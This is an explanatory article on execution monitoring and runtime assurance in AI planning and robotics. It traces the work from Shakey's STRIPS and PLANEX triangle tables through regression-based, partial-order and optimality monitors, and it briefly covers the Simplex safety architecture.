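# Execution monitoring and runtime assurance: detecting when a plan's assumptions fail

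## What does a plan take for granted?

Execution monitoring and runtime assurance both handle situations where the world differs from what a machine's designers assumed. Execution monitoring comes from AI planning, the field that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. An execution monitor compares the observed world with the conditions that the rest of the plan needs. If one of those conditions turns out to be false, the system repairs the plan or computes a new one. Runtime assurance comes from control engineering and uses a trusted mechanism to override a capable but unverified controller when safety requires it.

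Engineers use execution monitoring and runtime assurance alongside validation, which checks before execution that a plan reaches its goal, or stays safe, according to a model of the world and of what actions do to it. A plan can pass a flawless check and still fail, because the check tests it only against the model.

### A robot, a box and a door

Teaching slides on knowledge representation by Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the example of a robot that moves between rooms and pushes boxes. In a simplified version, the robot must fetch a box from another room. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment. In the first state, the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms. Each of the robot's two actions has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are a list of facts to delete from the state and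 a list of facts to add.

| | Go through the door | Push the box through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is in the first room; the door connects it to the second | The robot and the box are in the first room; the door connects it to the second |
| Deletes | The robot is in the first room | The robot and the box are in the first room |
| Adds | The robot is in the second room | The robot and the box are in the second room |

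The format comes from STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. To work out the state after an action, the program removes the facts on the action's delete list from the old state and adds those on its add list. The obvious plan is for the robot to go through the door to room 2 and then push the box back through it to room 1. After the first action, the robot and the box are both in room 2, so the preconditions of the push hold. After the push, both are in room 1, which satisfies the goal "the box is in room 1".

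*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), a paper about a program that checks plans automatically, defines a valid plan as one that is executable and whose final state satisfies the goal. For a plan a₁, …, aₖ that starts in state s₀, the preconditions of each action aᵢ must hold in the state sᵢ₋₁ before it, carrying out aᵢ produces sᵢ, and the goal must hold in sₖ. Each of these states is a list computed from the model. The organisers of a 2002 planning competition used the program on several thousand plans, and the definition was what they needed to check whether the planners had tracked these states correctly.

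But no precondition in the table requires the door to be open, so the plan is still valid when the door is shut, and the robot drives into it. A modeller can add "the door is open" to both actions, and might then add that the doorway is wider than the box, the floor is dry, and the box is not screwed down. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field (Fritz, 2005), connects this to the qualification problem, which John McCarthy identified in 1977. The problem is that nobody can state all the preconditions under which an action has its intended effects. A plan assumption is anything that must be true of the world for the plan to work, including both the stated preconditions and any conditions the modeller left out.

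In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971), John Munson, a member of the Shakey team, distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions that interact with the world from the robot's descriptions of those actions. The second distinction is easy to overlook, but it affects how a failure can be fixed. If the robot's model merely places the box in the wrong room, one good observation corrects the state and the planner can start again. If the description of pushing is wrong, the planner may well return the same failing plan even when its state is accurate.

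### Six kinds of assumption

Most planning research has worked within what planners call the classical setting. Nau, in *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (2007), lists the eight restrictive assumptions behind it:

- the system has finitely many states;
- the controller knows the current state completely;
- each action has one possible outcome;
- nothing changes unless the controller acts;
- the goal is simply a set of end states;
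- the plan is a fixed sequence;
- actions take no time;
- the planner can ignore whatever happens while it is computing.

Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending, two of the field's practical successes, satisfy none of these assumptions. Even the errand with the box, which looks far simpler, depends on the world in at least six ways.

A plan assumes that its facts about the starting state are correct. If a cleaner moved the box to room 3 last night, the robot completes its first action and arrives in room 2, but has nothing to push. Facts like the box's location become outdated. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot whose model recorded when each changeable fact was observed and dropped the fact once it was too old, so that the planner used only recent knowledge.

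A plan also assumes that each action will have exactly the effects in its description. But the box may catch on the threshold, so that the robot arrives in room 1 without it. Or the box may drag a rug along and jam the door, a change the model doesn't include. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) use the term "STRIPS assumption" for the rule that an action affects only what is in its two lists.

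Small numerical errors in the modelled effects of actions can make a plan fail. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues) compared two valid plans for a toy car that must travel between 99 and 101 units and finish almost at rest. The slow plan lasts 25 time units and the fast one 17. The study varied the car's drag and the strength of its acceleration at random around the values in the model, and estimated from 1,000 samples how often each plan still reached the goal. With errors of up to 1%, the slow plan succeeded an estimated 99–100% of the time and the fast plan 54–60%. With errors of up to 5%, the estimates fell to 18–22% for the slow plan and 9–12% for the fast one. The slow plan did better because the car mostly stayed below the speed at which drag sets in, so an error in the drag mattered less. In every failure,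 all the preconditions held and the car could carry out all its actions, but it stopped in the wrong place.

Other people can also invalidate a plan. If someone closes the door while the robot is in room 2, the plan no longer works, even though all its assumptions held at the start. STRIPS could not represent this because, as Fikes and Nilsson say, it assumed that only the planned actions changed anything.

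The example leaves out durations and physical limits because its actions are instantaneous and consume no resources. A real robot's battery may run out in the doorway. Richer planning languages can express such limits, but they are harder to check. Howey and colleagues discuss a battery whose charge must stay above a critical level throughout an action, and they warn that testing a condition at the start and the end is enough only if the quantity changes linearly. One of their sample conditions requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay positive for t between 0 and 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 1 it is −1. Even a validator that handles this correctly checks only the battery in the model, and the robot's actual battery may perform worse because of its age.

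A plan assumes that the robot's sensors are accurate enough. Nau treats observation as a function from states to sensor readings. If several states give the same reading, the robot knows only that it is in one of them. For example, if a sensor locates the robot but not the box, the robot can't tell whether the push worked. The robot can also miss a real failure if it mistakes a shadow for the box, or detect a false one if its camera misses the box in poor light. Shakey's monitor treated its sensor readings as correct.

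Finally, the goal must match what the person wanted. "The box is in room 1" is true even if the box arrives crushed, blocks the only exit or is the wrong box. Some of these mismatches come from carelessness, but Howey and colleagues also describe real planning goals that no planning language can express, because they are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change. A goal can also be too strict. Percassi and colleagues note that a general survey of an area often suffices in underwater exploration, and that a vehicle that misses its exact waypoints has not failed in any way that matters to its operators. A wrong goal is the hardest of the six to catch during execution, because a monitor that compares the world with what the plan needs will detect no problem.

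### After something goes wrong

A system handles a mismatch by noticing it, diagnosing it, and then responding. To notice it, the system compares the state it observes after each action with the state the model predicted.

Diagnosis is harder because the robot can detect only symptoms. Fichtner and colleagues list some reasons why a robot might get stuck: it has lost track of its position, a person is in the way, the floor has a bump that its sensors cannot detect, or someone has closed a door. When their robot's routine for travelling to an office failed, it returned a specific status where possible (motors stalled, path blocked by an obstacle, path blocked by a door, time run out), which narrowed the possible causes. They also recommend dividing a long journey into short actions, such as passing one door or crossing one room, because a failure then has fewer possible causes.

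Fritz adds a step between diagnosis and response, which is to decide whether the mismatch matters. For example, somebody may have moved a chair in room 3, or the robot may be two centimetres to the left of its position in the model. Such differences arise all the time in real environments, and a robot that reacted to every one would never finish its task.

If the mismatch is harmless, the robot carries on. If the box slipped during the push, the robot can retry, but if the description of the action is wrong, it can end up repeating the action forever. If the door is shut but not locked, plan repair is enough: the system inserts "open the door" and keeps the rest of the plan. If the door is locked, the robot may have to replan, computing a new plan from the current state, perhaps with a route through room 3. It can also stop, ask a person for the key, or fall back on a simple routine that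 its designers prepared, such as returning to the charging point.

Some surprises are welcome. If a colleague has already carried the box to room 1, the right response is to do nothing more.

Replanning is the common choice in current robots. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes how systems that produce sequential plans update their state after each action and plan again if the observation is unexpected. This keeps the model simple and the planning fast. However, the planner does not consider the different ways an action might turn out, so it has no basis for sending the robot to look at the door before it sets off. Replanning also works only if the goal can still be reached from the current state. If a robot that can only push has pushed the box into a corner where it cannot get behind it, the goal is out of reach, and the robot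 is in what is called a dead end. No later planning can fix this, so the robot has to notice the problem before that last push.

### Reaching the goal and staying safe

Execution monitoring mostly protects the goal. It checks whether the rest of the plan will still work, and if not, the usual response is to make another plan. This approach goes back to the robot Shakey, whose monitor looked up what each remaining step needed in a chart called a triangle table. Researchers have since extended it to office robots, aircraft and much else, but they have not fully resolved the original difficulty. *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and De Bortoli, 2024) still names failing actions, uncertain observations and unmodelled events as the challenges to address.

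Runtime assurance mostly protects safety. In the classic design, the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified primary controller normally runs the system, a simpler backup controller can keep it safe, and a trusted decision module switches between them. The module has to switch to the backup before a safety rule is broken. Suppose the only rule is that the robot must not hit anyone, and the robot is moving at 1 metre per second with brakes that slow it by 0.5 metres per second each second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If a person is standing 80 centimetres ahead, the robot is still in the constraint set, the states that break no safety rule at this moment, but it can no longer avoid the collision by braking. If it cannot steer clear either, it has left the safe set, which contains only the states in the constraint set from which the machine can keep obeying the rules for ever. The backup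 controller has to take over while the robot is still in the safe set.

The two aims, staying safe and completing the task, can conflict. A robot that halts in room 2 and stays there may be safe, but it has not fetched the box. A new plan may deliver the box but take the robot through a crowded corridor. Designers therefore often want both kinds of protection in one machine. Fichtner and colleagues' robot could reason about why a delivery had failed and plan a recovery, while a lower level handled obstacle avoidance and speed control, which the planning level could not switch off.

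## How did Shakey notice that its plan had failed?

The first version of Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute completed in 1969, could not notice that its plan had failed. A simple program turned each step of the plan into a call to a routine that moved the robot, and nothing checked the results. Raphael (1972) explains in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* that a long plan had virtually no chance of success, even if it was essentially correct, because one small error during execution could make everything after it go wrong.

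Shakey was a radio-controlled cart with a television camera, touch sensors around its edge and a bar for pushing boxes. The team kept the cart for the second version, completed in 1971, but replaced almost all the software. STRIPS now made the plans, and a new program called PLANEX supervised their execution. After each action, PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan would still work. To do that, it needed a record of why each step was in the plan.

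### What STRIPS passed to PLANEX

To build a plan, STRIPS had to prove from its model that each action's preconditions would hold when the action was due, and that the goal would hold at the end. A typical model of Shakey's rooms contained about 160 statements, but each proof used only some of them. For example, a proof that the robot can push a box out of room 2 needs the locations of the robot and the box, but not the contents of room 3.

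*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) reports that PLANEX received the sequence of actions, the facts each action would add to the model, and the facts STRIPS had used to prove each action's preconditions and the goal. These facts showed what each action was for. For example, if going through a door adds "the robot is in room 2", and STRIPS used that fact to prove the preconditions of a push, then the robot goes through the door in order to push.

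In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) store this information in a triangle table. Their example is the errand from the previous section, where GOTHRU means going through door 1 and PUSHTHRU means pushing box 1 back. The goal here is to have any box in room 1.

The table has one row for each action and a last row for the goal. The first column contains facts from the starting state, and each later column contains facts that one of the actions added.

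Both of GOTHRU's preconditions come from the starting state, so they go in the first column of the first row.

PUSHTHRU requires the robot and the box to be in room 2. The box was there from the start, but GOTHRU moved the robot there, so the robot's location goes in GOTHRU's column. PUSHTHRU also requires a door from room 2 to room 1. The model lists door 1 only as connecting room 1 to room 2, so the proof uses a general rule that if a door connects x to y, it also connects y to x.

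In the last row, "the robot is in room 2" no longer appears in GOTHRU's column, because the push deletes it. The push adds the new locations of the robot and the box. STRIPS proves the goal from the location of box 1 and the fact that box 1 is a box.

| | From the starting state | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: GOTHRU | \*The robot is in room 1; \*door 1 connects room 1 to room 2 | | |
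| Row 2: PUSHTHRU | \*Box 1 is in room 2; \*door 1 connects room 1 to room 2; \*connections work both ways | \*The robot is in room 2 | |
| Row 3: goal | \*Box 1 is a box | (nothing left) | \*Box 1 is in room 1; the robot is in room 1 |

The asterisks show the marked clauses, which are the facts STRIPS used in the proof for that row. The robot's final location has no asterisk because it is a side effect that isn't needed for the goal.

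### Why a true kernel is enough

A kernel is the part of the table that matters at one point in the plan. Kernel i consists of row i and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of action i's own column. A kernel is true when all its marked clauses are true. For the errand, the kernels require the following:

- **Kernel 1:** the robot is in room 1, box 1 is in room 2, door 1 connects the rooms, connections work both ways, and box 1 is a box.
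- **Kernel 2:** the same, except that the robot is in room 2.
- **Kernel 3:** box 1 is in room 1, and box 1 is a box.

Fikes computes the same sets by working backwards from the goal, an early form of regression. For a plan with n actions, let Pᵢ be the facts used to prove the preconditions of action i, and Aᵢ the facts that action i adds. The last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, contains the facts used to prove the goal. The others follow from

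Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ minus Aᵢ).

Before an action starts, its own preconditions must hold, along with any conditions that the rest of the plan requires and the action will not produce.

If kernel i is true, the robot can run the rest of the plan from action i onwards. The kernel contains the whole of row i, so the preconditions of action i hold and the robot can carry it out. Kernel i+1 is kernel i without row i, plus a column of facts that action i has just made true. The remaining facts were already true, and the action has not deleted them, because the table drops a fact from every row after the action that deletes it. So kernel i+1 is also true, and the robot can carry out action i+1. The same argument applies to each later action until the last kernel is true, which means the robot has reached the goal.

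This guarantee holds only if the actions have the effects in their descriptions and nothing else interferes. PLANEX tested the kernels again after each action, so it never relied on the guarantee for more than one action at a time.

A plan can also work when its kernel is false. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, notes that the table records the facts used in the proof that STRIPS found, and there may be other proofs. In the errand, any box in room 1 would satisfy the goal, but the table refers to box 1. If someone had carried a different box into room 1, PLANEX would still have sent the robot to fetch box 1.

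### One procedure for skipping, retrying and replanning

PLANEX used the kernels as follows:

1. Test the kernels from the last to the first, and stop at the first true one.
2. If it is the last kernel, the robot has reached the goal, so finish.
3. If it is any other kernel, carry out the action that belongs to it, then return to step 1.
4. If no kernel is true, call STRIPS to replan.

When all goes well, kernels 1, 2 and 3 become true in turn and the robot carries out the plan in order. If a colleague has already brought box 1 to room 1, and the model includes this, kernel 3 is true at once and the robot does nothing. If the box slips off the push bar and the robot returns to room 1 without it, kernel 1 is true again, so the robot goes back for the box. If someone has moved the box to room 3, which has no door to room 1, none of the kernels is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan. PLANEX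 did not need separate rules for these cases or have to classify what had happened.

The backward order makes PLANEX choose the action closest to the goal among those that can start now. This sometimes corrected mistakes by the planner, STRIPS, which occasionally produced a plan in which one action undid the effects of another. The state after two such actions is the same as the state before them, so the kernel that follows them is already true, and PLANEX skips both.

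Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every step, which would have removed many execution problems, but they rejected this as too slow. In one of their tests, STRIPS needed 12 minutes and 26 seconds to find a plan with seven actions. Even testing the kernels was slow, because PLANEX used a theorem prover to check each fact. PLANEX saved time by testing the table one cell at a time. A false cell rules out every kernel that contains it, so PLANEX began with the cells shared by the most kernels. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other reliable method would test fewer cells on average, but did not find a proof.

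When PLANEX had to call STRIPS, it kept the old plan. Fikes's design gave STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, because one or two extra actions were often enough to make one of the kernels true. The robot could then continue with the old plan from that point.

### Plans with variables

STRIPS also generalised its plans before handing them over. First it replaced each occurrence of a constant in the table's first column, such as "room 1" or "door 1", with a different variable. Then it repeated the original proofs with the variables and kept only the restrictions that the proofs needed. For the errand, the robot must enter the room that contains the box, but it may start in one room and deliver the box to another.

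Before execution, PLANEX put back the constants that the goal required, box 1 and the destination, room 1. The robot's starting room, the location of the box and the choice of doors remained unspecified. A kernel now counted as true if at least one choice of values made all its marked clauses true.

Suppose the robot has strayed into room 3, and door 2 connects room 3 to room 2. The original plan starts in room 1, so it no longer applies as written. But kernel 1 of the general plan is true with room 3 as the starting room and door 2 as the first door. The robot can therefore go through door 2 and push the box to room 1 as before, without a new plan from STRIPS.

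### Three boxes and a closed door

Fikes illustrates the whole procedure with a longer task, in which the robot has to push boxes 1, 2 and 3 together. The model contains three errors. Box 1 is already next to box 2, but the model puts it elsewhere. A fifth box is missing from the model altogether. And door 1, between rooms 1 and 2, is shut, although the model lists it as open. STRIPS uses this faulty model to produce a plan with six actions:

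1. Go to box 1.
2. Push box 1 to box 2.
3. Go to room 2.
4. Go to box 3.
5. Push box 3 to room 1.
6. Push box 3 to box 2.

At first only kernel 1 is true, so the robot sets off for box 1. On the way it bumps into box 5. The routine for this action backs the robot away, takes a picture, adds the new box to the model and returns control to PLANEX. None of the facts in the table have changed, so kernel 1 is still the only true kernel and PLANEX repeats the action. This time the routine plans a path around box 5.

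The robot arrives where box 1 should be and touches nothing. The routine takes another picture and corrects the location of box 1 in the model. The model now shows that boxes 1 and 2 are next to each other, which is what the second action was meant to achieve. The highest true kernel is now kernel 3, so PLANEX skips the push and sends the robot towards room 2.

At door 1, the robot finds the door shut and corrects the model. Kernels 1 to 5 require the door to be open, because the robot has to push box 3 through it. Kernel 6 requires the robot and box 3 to be next to each other in room 1, and kernel 7 requires all three boxes to be together. None of these kernels is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS.

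STRIPS finds five actions that make kernel 6 true. The robot goes to room 3, then to room 2, then to box 3, and pushes the box back through room 3 to room 1. PLANEX uses a separate table for this detour and then returns to the old table, where only the final push remains.

Fikes calls this an "anticipated scenario". It explains how the design should behave and is not a record of a run.

### What happened on the real robot

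Fikes and colleagues report mostly experiments on planning. The robot's surroundings had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. The team tested STRIPS on five problems, with and without stored plans from earlier problems. Stored plans cut the total time for the fourth problem, including the time to generalise the plan, from 14 minutes and 9 seconds to 4 minutes and 37 seconds. STRIPS could solve the fifth problem, which needed 11 actions, only with stored plans, and took 9 minutes and 13 seconds. A separate series of eight problems ended with a 19-action plan to fetch three boxes from different rooms and push them together.

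These figures don't measure how well PLANEX handled failures. Shakey could not have carried out the plans for the third and fifth problems, which include opening a door. The robot had no way to do this, so the team had invented an action for it.

In one experiment that Fikes and colleagues describe, the robot had to go from one room through a second room to a third. In the second room, it found a box in front of the door it was supposed to use. PLANEX chose different values for the variables in the plan, and the robot went through a fourth room instead.

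*Research and Applications* (Raphael, Duda and colleagues, 1971), the report they cite for this experiment, describes it as still planned and gives only the expected results. In this version, the robot has to block a doorway with a box, and the experimenters put another box in its path. A vision routine takes a picture, measures the new box, adds it to the model and records that the door is blocked. PLANEX then finds the other route.

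Nilsson confirms that the team later carried out the planned experiments and filmed them. The film, Stanford Research Institute's *Shakey* (1972), is 25 minutes long and shows STRIPS and PLANEX controlling the robot, according to the project's annual report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Hart, Fikes and colleagues, 1972). So there is good evidence that the method worked on a physical robot at least once. How often it worked is unclear, because Fikes and colleagues do not say how many times the team tried or how many attempts failed. The robot's total experience was also small. In *Shakey* (2017), a retrospective with contributions from two of the robot's builders, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

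### What PLANEX could miss

PLANEX tested its kernels against the stored model and never consulted the sensors directly. Raphael explains that the routines that moved the robot also updated the model, and that higher-level programs assumed the model was always current. If someone took box 1 away while the robot was in another room, the model would still show the box in its old place, and the kernel would still test as true until a routine happened to detect the change.

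Shakey's detection of even the blocked door depended on its model marking a room's contents as unknown. The planned experiment took place in that room, which the team called the "mystery room", and the routines took pictures before the robot crossed it because its contents were listed as unknown. The model listed the contents of all the other rooms as known, so a new box in one of those would probably have gone unnoticed until the robot hit it.

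The team did deal with one kind of outdated fact, the robot's own position. The model included an estimate of the position error, which grew with every movement. When the error became too large for the next action, a routine photographed a nearby corner or doorpost and corrected the recorded position. The model also gave a probable error for each box's position, but the robot could not use a margin of 0.1 feet to detect that someone had taken a box to another room or shut a door. This mattered less in the laboratory because, as Raphael says, the robot was the only thing there that moved. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) likewise describes earlier work as limited to single robots in static environments.

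PLANEX could also repeat an action forever. In the errand, neither action has an open door as a precondition, so the triangle table doesn't mention one. If the door is shut, the robot drives up to it, stops, and remains in room 1. Kernel 1 is still true, so PLANEX sends the robot to the door again. It would do so even if the robot had detected the shut door and recorded it in the model, because no marked clause refers to the door being open or shut. The action descriptions in the experiments did require an open door, which solves this particular problem, but the same thing can happen with any assumption that the modeller left out.

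Repeating an action is useful only if something relevant has changed. With the three boxes, the second attempt succeeded because the routine had added box 5 to its map and could plan a better path. If a failed attempt does not change the model, the next attempt will be the same as the last. Neither Fikes nor Fikes and colleagues limit the number of attempts in the procedure. Raphael says that PLANEX could give up and ask a person for help, but not how it would determine when to do so.

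Calling STRIPS would not necessarily help if the action's description was wrong. Fikes and colleagues discuss an action that is supposed to make some fact true but consistently fails to, and they list three remedies: remove the fact from the action's description, add preconditions under which the action does work, or fix the routine that moves the robot. Choosing between them requires knowing why the action failed, and they had no algorithm for that. The kernels do not show why, because they contain only the facts that the plan needs. If the box is still in room 2 after a push, the kernels are the same whether the box slipped off the bar and is worth pushing again, or is too heavy to move.

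Finally, PLANEX tested the kernels only between actions. If the robot hit something during an action, a reflex in its lower-level software stopped the motors, but PLANEX could detect the problem only when the routine ended. In *Triangle Tables* (1985), Nilsson proposed the triangle table as the basis for a robot programming language in which several actions could run at once. In the 1990s, he and his students developed teleo-reactive programs, which, as Kuipers and colleagues explain, keep testing a list of conditions while an action is running. The robot switches actions as soon as the current action's condition is no longer the first true one on the list.

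## Which facts should a monitor watch?

PLANEX tested every fact that the rest of its plan needed, but it only had to look those facts up in a stored model. A robot that must go and look at a door, or ask somebody about it, needs time or effort for each check, so its designers have to choose which facts the execution monitor watches.

### Two extremes

Suppose a robot in room 1 has to move a box from room 2 to room 3 and finish on the charger in room 3. Its plan has three actions:

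| | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to room 2 | Robot in room 1; door A open | Robot in room 1 | Robot in room 2 |
| 2. Push the box to room 3 | Robot in room 2; box in room 2; door B open | Robot in room 2; box in room 2 | Robot in room 3; box in room 3 |
| 3. Plug in | Robot in room 3; charger free | (nothing) | Robot charging |

The monitor could check only the preconditions of the next action. Before the robot leaves room 1, these concern its location and the state of door A. If someone has locked door B, the robot doesn't discover this until it reaches room 2, and if the key is in room 1, the robot has to go back.

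At the other extreme, the monitor could check every fact that any later step needs, which adds the box, door B and the charger. It would then detect the locked door before the robot set off. But the robot can't see door B or the charger from room 1, so it would need cameras in the other rooms or a person to ask. The monitor would also raise needless alarms. If another robot is on the charger but will leave in two minutes, before the charger is needed, the monitor would still report a failure and the planner might start work on a new plan.

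*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2013) uses a traffic jam to make the same comparison. If a driver won't reach the jammed road for several hours, the jam may clear by then, so early news of it is worth little. But a driver who learns of the jam only on arrival is already stuck, and the best remaining route is probably poor.

### Working backwards from the goal

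Fikes computed Shakey's kernels with an early form of regression, which finds every fact that the rest of a plan needs. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, define it for STRIPS actions. If ψ is the set of facts that must hold after action a, the facts that must hold before it are

R(ψ, a) = (ψ minus Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a).

This applies only if a deletes none of the facts in ψ. If it does delete one, no earlier state will do. (The printed definition also requires every fact that a adds to be in ψ, which is stricter than necessary, because an extra effect does no harm.)

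For the three-action plan, regression gives these conditions:

- **Goal:** box in room 3, robot charging.
- **Before action 3:** box in room 3, robot in room 3, charger free. Action 3 will add "robot charging", so that fact drops out and the action's preconditions come in.
- **Before action 2:** robot in room 2, box in room 2, door B open, charger free. The push will put the robot and the box in room 3.
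- **Before action 1:** robot in room 1, door A open, box in room 2, door B open, charger free.

Door A stays on the list until the robot has gone through it, and the charger stays on until the robot plugs in. A fact that is never on the list, such as the state of a door to room 4, can change without affecting the plan.

Several systems after PLANEX attached conditions of this kind to their plans, but each computed them inside its own planner. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution*, showed that the conditions were all a form of regression, so a program can compute them for any sequence of actions, whichever planner produced it. They also proved that a monitor using these conditions continues exactly when, according to the model, some remaining part of the plan will still reach the goal.

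### Plans with parallel branches

Shakey's plans were simple sequences. SIPE, a planner David Wilkins developed at SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), could produce plans with parallel branches and several levels of detail. Its monitor used links between each condition in a plan and the later step that needed it, which showed how long the condition had to stay true (Wilkins 1984, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*).

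When something unexpected happened, a person typed in the new facts. SIPE deduced what followed from them and inserted an imaginary action called "Mother Nature", whose effects were the unexpected changes. It then searched the rest of the plan for six kinds of problem:

- the event has undone the main effect of the action just completed;
- a condition that was true earlier, and that a later step still needs, is now false;
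- an action refers to something unknown, such as the location of a lost object;
- a condition that the planner expected to find true later will be false;
- a condition that justified the planner's choice of method no longer holds;
- the results of parallel branches will not all be true when the branches rejoin.

Shakey's kernels did not distinguish between an object being in the way and the chosen method no longer suiting the situation, though the two need different repairs. The robot can move an object, but if the method no longer suits the situation, the planner has to replace that whole part of the plan.

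In one example, SIPE had to put block A on block C and, in parallel, put any blue block on any red block. It chose blue block B2 and red block R2. While it was moving A, the user reported that block D had appeared on top of R2. SIPE deduced that R2 was no longer clear, found that this caused a problem in the parallel branch, and put B2 on red block R1 instead. When Wilkins ruled out R1, SIPE kept R2 as the target and first moved D to the table.

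SIPE's monitor relied on a user to type in the facts. It assumed that the reports were correct and that as little as possible had gone wrong. If a user reported that A was not on B, SIPE inferred that the top of B was clear but did not check whether B had moved. Wilkins also notes that SIPE could keep proposing the same repair for a recurring error.

Fritz and McIlraith summarise a different approach by De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), who monitored robot programs written in Golog. This language is based on the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about what is true after a sequence of actions. Each time their monitor detected a discrepancy, it used projection, which means that it worked forwards from the actual situation to check whether the rest of the program would still succeed. In the box example, it would simulate going to room 2 and then find that the push was impossible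 because door B was locked. Projection repeats this work after every discrepancy, whereas regression does most of its work before execution by preparing a list of conditions, which leaves only a quick comparison for later. However, projection does not need a fixed sequence of steps, which a program with loops may not have.

Muise and colleagues applied regression to partially ordered plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. Suppose a robot has to take letters 1, 2 and 3 from the mail room to three offices, in any order. A planner that produces only sequences might choose the order 1, 2, 3. Before the robot starts, a colleague delivers letter 2. Regression through the fixed sequence gives three conditions:

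- all three letters are in the mail room;
- letter 1 is delivered and the other two are in the mail room;
- letters 1 and 2 are delivered and letter 3 is in the mail room.

None of them is true, so a monitor for the sequence would trigger replanning. But the order 2, 1, 3 would have worked just as well, and the condition for its last two deliveries is true, so the robot can deliver letters 1 and 3 without replanning.

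A monitor that checked every ordering separately would be slow, because ten independent actions have more than 3.6 million orderings. Muise and colleagues' program regresses the goal directly through the partially ordered plan and computes each shared condition once. It then turns the conditions into a decision diagram, which tests one fact at a time and leads either to the action closest to the goal or to a call for a new plan.

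Muise and colleagues tested the method on five sets of problems from planning competitions. Even for plans with only one possible order, the diagram selected an action 2 to 17 times faster than a monitor that went through the list of conditions. When flexible orderings were included, the monitor could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states, though this count includes states that could never occur. The largest gains came from problems designed to show the method's strengths. In one set of these, the simulation made a randomly chosen fact false at every step. The monitor for a fixed sequence reached the goal less often as the plans grew longer, while the new monitor always reached it. The diagrams can become very large, however. A plan with k independent actions has 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, and the method became impractical when k was above 15.

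### Facts that follow from other facts

Some preconditions are derived from other facts rather than changed directly by an action. For example, whether room 3 is reachable depends on which doors are open, and a planner can compute this with rules called axioms. Such derived facts make regression harder. If one route to room 3 goes through doors A and B and another through doors C and D, the condition for reaching it is that A and B are open or C and D are open. In a large building, the condition could list a huge number of routes.

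*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) replaces the full condition with a single list of basic facts that is enough to guarantee the result. The facts come from the state that the plan expects at that point, and the paper compares three ways to choose them. The crudest keeps every basic fact. The second keeps only those that the relevant rules mention, which here means all four doors. The third goes through that shorter list one fact at a time and drops a fact if the result still follows from those that remain. If all four doors are open, this method can drop A and B, so the monitor has to watch only C and D.

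The shorter list can cause false alarms. If someone shuts door C, the monitor reports a failure even though the robot could still go through A and B. The third method also cannot handle rules that depend on a derived fact being false, because proving that room 3 is unreachable requires ruling out every route.

Little and Muise tested their monitor on eight sets of problems, with 10,000 simulated runs for each problem and each version of the method. In every run, the simulation changed one basic fact at a random step of the plan. A run counted as a recovery if the new state satisfied one of the stored conditions, which meant the robot could continue without a new plan.

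In the six sets where it applied, the third method let the monitor ignore an average of 25–73% of the basic facts, compared with 0.5–31% for the crudest method. Once the list had been shortened for the goal, shortening it again at every step made no difference.

Recovery was less impressive. Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time, but the rates they report for the smallest and largest problem in each set are mostly lower. The rates range from 0.25% to 72% for the smallest problems, averaging about 37%, and from 0.19% to 48% for the largest, averaging about 19%. In a set of maze problems, the rate fell from 41% on the smallest maze to 0.19% on the largest. When the monitor did call for replanning, some of the changes must have ruined the plan, and others must have triggered a needless alarm because the stored list was too strict. The experiment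 did not separate the two cases because computing the exact condition for comparison took too long.

### When the plan still works but a better one exists

All of these monitors watch for facts that would make the plan fail. But a change can also make the plan a poor choice without making it fail. Suppose the planner sent the robot the long way round because door C was shut. The plan does not need door C to be shut, so regression never puts this fact on the list, and the robot will still go the long way round if door C opens.

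One solution is to record the reasons for the planner's choices. Fritz and McIlraith describe a 1998 system by Veloso, Pollack and Cox that did this and used the record to respond to changes during planning. With such a record, the planner would reconsider the route when door C opened. However, Fritz and McIlraith say the system's treatment of whether the alternative was now better was informal and limited.

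Their own method gives a guarantee by using A* search, which extends partial plans in order of estimated total cost. The estimate is the cost so far plus a guess at the remaining cost that is never too high. When the search finds the best plan, it also has a list of the partial plans it did not pursue. Their estimates are at least as high as the chosen plan's cost, and completing them cannot cost less than estimated, so none can beat the chosen plan.

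Fritz and McIlraith keep this list, along with the options the planner rejected as impossible. They use regression to express the cost and preconditions of each alternative in terms of the current state. When a fact changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that mention it. If every possible alternative has an estimated cost at least as high as the current plan's, the plan is still the best one.

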